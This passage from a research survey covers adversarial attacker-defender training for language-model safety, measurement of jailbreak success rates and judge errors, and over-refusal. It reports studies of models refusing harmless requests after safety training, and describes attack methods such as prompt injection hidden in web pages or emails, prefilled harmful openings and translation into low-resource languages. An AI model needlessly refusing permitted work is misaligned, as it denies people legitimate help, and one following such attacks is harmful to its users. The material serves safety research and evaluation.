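| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 |

AdvGame defended far better against natural-language attacks but no better against optimized suffixes, which its attacker never generates. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell slightly, from 29.9% to 27.6%, while its score on the similar ArenaHard test rose from 55.5% to 61.3%.

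The ablations are surprising:

| Change to AdvGame | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| Current models write the training text | 19.9 | 49.5 |

Training the attacker, the feature that defines these methods, mattered least of the three. The last row is the most relevant to comparing on-policy and off-policy data. AdvGame normally samples prompts and replies from copies of the two models whose weights are a moving average over recent updates. These slightly off-policy samples worked much better than fully on-policy ones. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the averaging keeps a model from overfitting to its latest changes. So the data should apparently come from a model close to the current one, though not necessarily the current one itself.

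In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft team (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO instead of DPO. Training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 85.9% to 31.7%, and training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker cut it to 21.2%. The larger attacker also made the defender more cautious, so it answered 88.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts instead of 95.6%.

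Their training and AdvGame's both left compliance on XSTest almost unchanged. Their defenders answer 93.6% or more of the prompts, and the untrained model scored 95.6% in their own tests. They copied AdvGame's figure of 81.2% from the earlier paper, where the same untrained model scored 82.4%. The advantage they report over AdvGame therefore comes from the way each team measured compliance.

The main tests of all three methods attack the defender through the prompt, so they don't show whether it would recover from a prefilled harmful opening. In these loops, the defender is trained on this recovery only when an attack gets it to write such an opening itself.

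### How the loop goes wrong

Attackers tend to repeat whatever works. In the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. An adapting defender doesn't always prevent this. When Bullwinkel and colleagues updated both sides, the attacker still settled on a few framings. Two methods for keeping its choice of tokens varied didn't solve the problem, and they think the narrow attacks may explain why an older family of role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 24% of the time. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists the defender's adaptation as a possible cause of narrowing, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found.

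Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, reward variety directly. They sort attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 risk categories and 10 styles. If $H$ is the entropy of the distribution over cells, which is highest when all cells are equally full, an attack earns

$$R_{\text{div}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\text{increase in } H \text{ from this attack}}{\text{largest increase possible from any cell}}\right)$$

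An attack in the emptiest cell earns about 1, no matter how many attacks the archive already holds. A reworded version of an old attack earns nothing extra because it falls into the same cell.

As the attacker moves on, the defender may also forget how to resist earlier attacks. Dinan and colleagues avoided most of this forgetting by retraining on every earlier round, but that takes more computation as rounds accumulate. Yu and colleagues instead replay selected old attacks. They estimate the success rate of an attack with $s$ recorded successes and $f$ failures as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. One success followed by one refusal gives 0.5, so the attack stays in the archive. After three refusals the estimate falls to 0.33, and the method removes the attack. The method also shrinks old counts each round because they come from earlier versions of the defender. Yu and colleagues report better robustness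 to unfamiliar attacks.

Defenders may also learn to refuse too much, even when the training loop includes harmless requests. AdvGame training cut the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. When Paulus and colleagues trained the same model with Self-RedTeam themselves, they measured 72.8%, far below the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report.

The judge is another weak point because its mistakes affect the training of both models. In *MART*, the reward model that selected the training replies also measured an 84.7% drop in unsafe replies to handwritten attacks, while human annotators found a drop of 53.7%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. When AdvGame's judge scored replies separately, its training rewards looked better but the independent safety results got worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the defender no reward for switching to a non-Latin script in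 reply to an English request, since this could confuse the judge. Self-RedTeam's gains seem more solid because they also appeared with judges not used in its training.

Finally, the attacks may drift away from anything a real user would write. In *CHASE* (2026), the attack success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds as the attacker trained against stronger defenders, but the average convincingness of the successful attacks fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Self-RedTeam's attacks had nearly three times the perplexity of those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher perplexity as a sign of novelty, but it could also mean the attacks are less natural.

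A defender can do well against the attacker it trained with and still fail against a different one. *DARWIN* (2026) tested released defenders from LSA and MAGIC, two other methods that train an attacker and defender together. DARWIN's attacker, which keeps adding to a pool of strategies, succeeded more than 92% of the time against all of them.

### What developers report

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of such a loop at a large developer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that started from GPT-5.5 and was trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning phase of a recent GPT-5 model. It is used mainly for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the target model reads during a task.

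OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, it used GPT-Red's attacks during reinforcement learning, training on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and up to 89% in some. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. On one difficult type of direct injection, GPT-5.6's robustness was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained without strong automated attackers. The two models differ in many other ways, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to GPT-Red.

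A controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model is better evidence. Defenders improved fastest and became most robust when the attacker trained alongside them instead of staying fixed. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders led it to target the particular weaknesses of each.

GPT-Red also trains on harmful requests that a model should refuse. A rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. Filters reject attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for it in another form, and attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. But Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on such requests and on attacks over several turns. Their robustness figures for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection. Following hidden instructions is a different failure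 from answering a harmful question, so these figures are weak evidence about refusal.

Wallace and colleagues say that rewarding models for resisting malicious inputs is common practice, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. They say the inputs come from human red-teamers, prompted models or attacks on deployed systems, and that these datasets are small enough for models to overfit to the attacks in them.

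## Telling better refusal from more refusal

A low attack success rate may only mean that a model refuses more of everything, or that the test attacks were weak, few in number or too similar to those used in training. To support a claim that refusal generalizes, researchers need four kinds of test:

- Harmful requests that are absent from the training data, preferably on different subjects.
- Kinds of attack that training left out. For prefilling, this means openings of an unfamiliar kind, length or position.
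- Attackers that adapt to the finished model, like the ones Han and colleagues trained against each of their defended models.
- Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Adaptive testing has broken many published defenses, including most of the 12 in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

### Average success and requests broken at least once

"Attack success rate" can refer to two different quantities. Suppose a tester makes $K$ attempts on each of $n$ harmful requests, and $s_{it}$ is 1 if attempt $t$ on request $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Then

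$$\text{average rate}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{K}s_{it},\qquad \text{share broken}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_t s_{it}$$

The average rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the share broken is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

Fu and colleagues report both for the models they trained with OPSA, which corrects replies that the model samples during training. In one test they combined 159 harmful requests with 113 jailbreak templates written by people and sampled three replies each time, for a total of 339 attempts per request. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

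| Training | Average rate | Share broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 100% |
| The model's own frozen traces | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| Live replies (OPSA) | 0.7% | 61.6% |

Someone who tried every template would get a harmful answer to about nine in ten requests from one trained model and six in ten from the other, even though both models seem nearly safe when judged by the average rate.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. If every attempt in this test had been equally likely to succeed, then at the average rates of 1.4% and 0.7%, at least one attempt would have succeeded on 99% and 91% of requests. The measured shares are lower, so the successes must have been concentrated on some requests, especially after live training.

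The two measures can also rank models differently. On the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, training on frozen traces gave a lower average rate than training on live replies (26.1% compared with 31.5%) but a higher share broken (100% compared with 96.9%).

The share of requests broken rises with the number of attempts, so it can be compared only between models that faced the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such a mismatch to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Fu and colleagues' prefilling test made only three attempts per request, so its results can't be compared with those from the 339 template attempts.

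Similarly, testing only one version of an attack can understate how often an attacker would succeed. If two versions each succeed on 40% of the requests but on none of the same ones, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 80%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the share of requests on which at least one tested version succeeds.

### What the judge counts as a success

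More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 29% of requests after 339 attempts at each. Some of the 61.6% above could therefore be judging errors, although the same judge scored all three models.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters, using 50 AdvBench requests and three open models. When they translated the requests into languages with little training data, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a Qwen3 model that scored whether each reply was specific and convincing. They reviewed one model's 50 selected replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

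Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama-2-7B-Chat each request 100 times without any jailbreak, using the default sampling temperature of a popular program for running models. With a single attempt per request, neither judge had counted any request as broken. With 100 attempts, the phrase search counted all 50 requests as broken and the Qwen3 judge counted half. The true share is uncertain because neither judge was checked against human labels and some of the replies were incoherent. But the experiment shows that one refusal per request reveals little about a model that samples its replies.

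### Measuring discrimination

A better judge doesn't help if the test contains only harmful requests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh test prompts, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.836, where 1 would mean that both refusal rates ranked the models in the same order. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. XSTest's results had a weak negative correlation with SSP-Bench's measure of over-refusal, so a good XSTest score alone is limited evidence that a model rarely refuses harmless requests.

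Youden's $J$, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two sides:

$$J=P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{should refuse})-P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmless})$$

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Perfect discrimination scores 1.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) used $J$ to compare 19 leading models in May 2026. It has 47 sets of three biology prompts, and each set presents the same task at three levels of risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a $J$ 65% lower than that of earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests, which suggests it mainly refused more of the legitimate ones. A yes-or-no label also hides partial help. In one comparison, half of the 18 models tended to respond to the riskiest requests with warnings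 and then help anyway.

### Refusals on one narrow topic

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion, such as propaganda, while still answering factual questions about politics. The model generated the refusals itself, as in *ThinkSafe*, and a classifier kept only the replies it classified as refusals.

After four passes through the political refusals, with no harmless examples, refusal of harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. The average rate of unsafe replies on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which cover many other kinds of harm, fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But refusals of safe XSTest prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%, so the drop in unsafe replies may partly reflect more refusal overall rather than generalization from one topic.

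The table applies the idea behind $J$ to these results, using safe replies to harmful prompts in place of refusals. The last row gives *ThinkSafe*'s published results for the same model. All figures are percentages.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Refusals on XSTest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 2.0 | 71.7 |
| Political refusals only | 99.9 | 74.0 | 25.9 |
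| General refusals and harmless examples (*ThinkSafe*) | 94.4 | 1.2 | 93.2 |

By this measure, training on political refusals alone left the model much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The two studies may have used different prompts and sampling settings, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully.

Much of the apparent generalization disappeared when the training mix included general harmless data. After 12 passes in one such run, XSTest refusals were down to 13.2%, but the unsafe rate on the three broad benchmarks was 18.5%, not far below the untrained model's 26.26%. The comparison is only approximate because the runs also differ in length and in how the refusals were built.

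### When the model won't write the refusal

Self-generated data also has coverage gaps. When told to refuse and given one attempt per prompt, Qwen3-8B failed to produce an accepted refusal for 8,009 political prompts (19.88%). Discarding these prompts may remove the ones where the model most needs training.

*ThinkSafe* discarded only 0.16% of the same model's replies to general harmful prompts, though its filter accepted any safe reply. The untrained model also refused fewer than one in ten of the political prompts, so it presumably did not classify most of them as harmful. Self-generated refusals are therefore hardest to get when a developer wants to teach the model a boundary it does not already follow.

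López-Ávila and colleagues tried two repairs:

- Escalation retries the failed prompts, first with the same instruction and then with a stronger one. It left 79 prompts, or 0.20%, without a refusal.
- Grafting takes a neutral refusal that the model wrote for another prompt and attaches it to the failed one. This is cheaper, but the refusal is off-policy for its new prompt and can't address what the user asked.

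The repairs kept the difficult prompts in the training data, but the study doesn't establish that this made the final model better. Grafting may have made the model refuse more harmless prompts. When another model wrote the answers to the harmless examples, XSTest refusals were 25.2% with grafted data and 15.2% with the single-attempt data. This 10-point difference is only slightly larger than the 8 points by which two otherwise identical runs could differ.

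Replacing those answers with the model's own, checked by the classifier, reduced the two figures to 4.4% and 5.2% but slightly increased unsafe replies. The other model's answers had not been checked this way, so the improvement could come from the check as well as from the change of source.

### Boundary pairs

To teach the intended boundary more directly, the team generated pairs of prompts about the same subject. One prompt might ask what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, while the other asks for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. Because the subject is the same, a model can distinguish the prompts only by what the user wants done. Developers choose where to draw the line, and many would allow the second request.

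Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to training reduced refusals on 1,539 new pairs, from 32.94% to 4.16% for the harmless prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% for the harmful ones. $J$ therefore rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

Harmless data, like harmful data, seems to correct only mistakes on prompts similar to those it contains. In a later comparison, similar harmless data cut refusals of the harmless political prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, but XSTest refusals stayed at 13.2%. The same pipeline also generated both the training and test pairs, and the team had not fully checked them for near-duplicates.

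### Harmless words that become cues for refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how these mistakes arise. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless parts. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, includes the words "Can you help me" and mentions creating a video. Training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the harmless parts can also become cues for refusal, which the paper calls refusal triggers.

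To test this, the team had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For instance, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama-3-8B without safeguards refused 3.6% of the resulting prompts before safety training and 71.4% after supervised training on refusals and harmless examples. It refused fewer of the looser rewordings, which dropped some of the original details, but still refused 45.4% of the loosest.

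Recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a compliant opening, didn't prevent over-refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 22.2% of the cleaned-up prompts before training on these examples and 66.9% afterward.

The remedy is to pair the cleaned-up prompts with helpful answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The figures in the table are percentages. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and the hard part of OR-Bench resemble harmful requests, while GSM8K contains school math problems. The attack success rates are for HEx-PHI, with prefilling for the recovery-trained model.

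| Training | Harmless data | Refusals, JailbreakBench | Refusals, OR-Bench | Refusals, GSM8K | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Llama-3 | Alpaca | 96.0 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, Llama-3 | Matched | 56.0 | 59.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Recovery, Llama-2 | Alpaca | 92.0 | 99.9 | 51.2 | 3.3 |
| Recovery, Llama-2 | Matched | 39.0 | 55.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama-3 | Alpaca | 67.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
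| Reinforcement learning, Llama-3 | Matched | 18.0 | 57.1 | 0.0 | 9.7 |

The matched examples greatly reduced needless refusals in all three kinds of training but made the models slightly less safe. Even with these examples, every model still refused more than half of the OR-Bench prompts.

The Alpaca results are suspiciously bad. A model that has just trained on thousands of ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse 96% of school mathematics problems, and Lu and colleagues' models, which also trained mostly on ordinary instructions, didn't. The matched data may therefore have been compared with a weak baseline. A more convincing experiment replaced the matched prompts with looser rewordings. Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3% as the rewordings moved further from the harmful originals, so closeness to the harmful data seems to matter.

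The measurements are also crude, because both the refusal rates and the attack success rates come from searching responses for refusal phrases. By this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 4.9% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before training. Using GPT-5.1 as the judge, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that the same model complied with only 26.5% of a held-out sample from that collection.

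### Why correct labels are not enough

Chen and colleagues ask why a model refuses harmless lookalikes even when its training data pairs them with helpful answers. Their explanation compares three gradients. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the average gradient of the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals. For a harmless lookalike, let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ be the gradient if its target were a refusal and $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient for its correct, helpful target. A small step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes the model's preference for refusing the lookalike by approximately

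$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(\text{helpful answer}\mid x)}\approx\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}},\;g_{\text{harm}}\rangle$$

Learning to refuse the lookalike would change the weights in much the same way as learning to refuse the harmful requests, so the right-hand side tends to be positive. The gradients of different harmful examples also point in similar directions, so they add up, while those of the lookalikes vary more in direction.

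The method removes the main directions of the harmful-request gradients from the updates on lookalikes and trains the model to represent harmful requests and lookalikes differently. The training set had 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 lookalikes. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance with the held-out OR-Bench prompts rose from 26.5% to 77.0%. On OKTest, which supplied no training prompts, it rose from 76.0% to 97.0%. The share of safe replies to JailbreakBench's harmful requests stayed at 96%.

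Most of this gain came from the data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning with lookalikes from the same sources reached 66.0% on OR-Bench and 92.3% on OKTest, also with 96% safe replies. The lookalikes came from three broad collections, which may be why their benefit carried over to a new collection, unlike that of the political pairs.

### Command A's division of labor

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a 111-billion-parameter production model for businesses, describes a related approach. The developers split their safety data into examples where the model should refuse and examples where it should answer, so that they could adjust the balance during training. The harmless prompts included requests for information about sensitive topics and requests that shared the vocabulary and structure of unsafe ones. The developers kept apologies out of the preferred refusals because a model can easily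 learn the apology instead of the reason for refusing.

With both 8-billion- and 111-billion-parameter models, the developers found that supervised fine-tuning improved safety more efficiently, but offline preference tuning, which trains on stored preference pairs, was crucial for limiting over-refusal. They therefore combined the two in one stage with equal weight, using supervised examples to reinforce safety and preference pairs to reinforce helpfulness. For the pairs they used IPO, a method related to DPO that performed about as well.

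Cohere's recipe differs from the usual use of DPO for safety because the model learns to refuse mostly by imitation, and the preference pairs counteract the side effects of that imitation. The report gives no figures for the comparison. It attributes the largest improvement in both safety and helpfulness to a final phase that alternated between training on stored preference pairs and reinforcement learning on the model's own replies.
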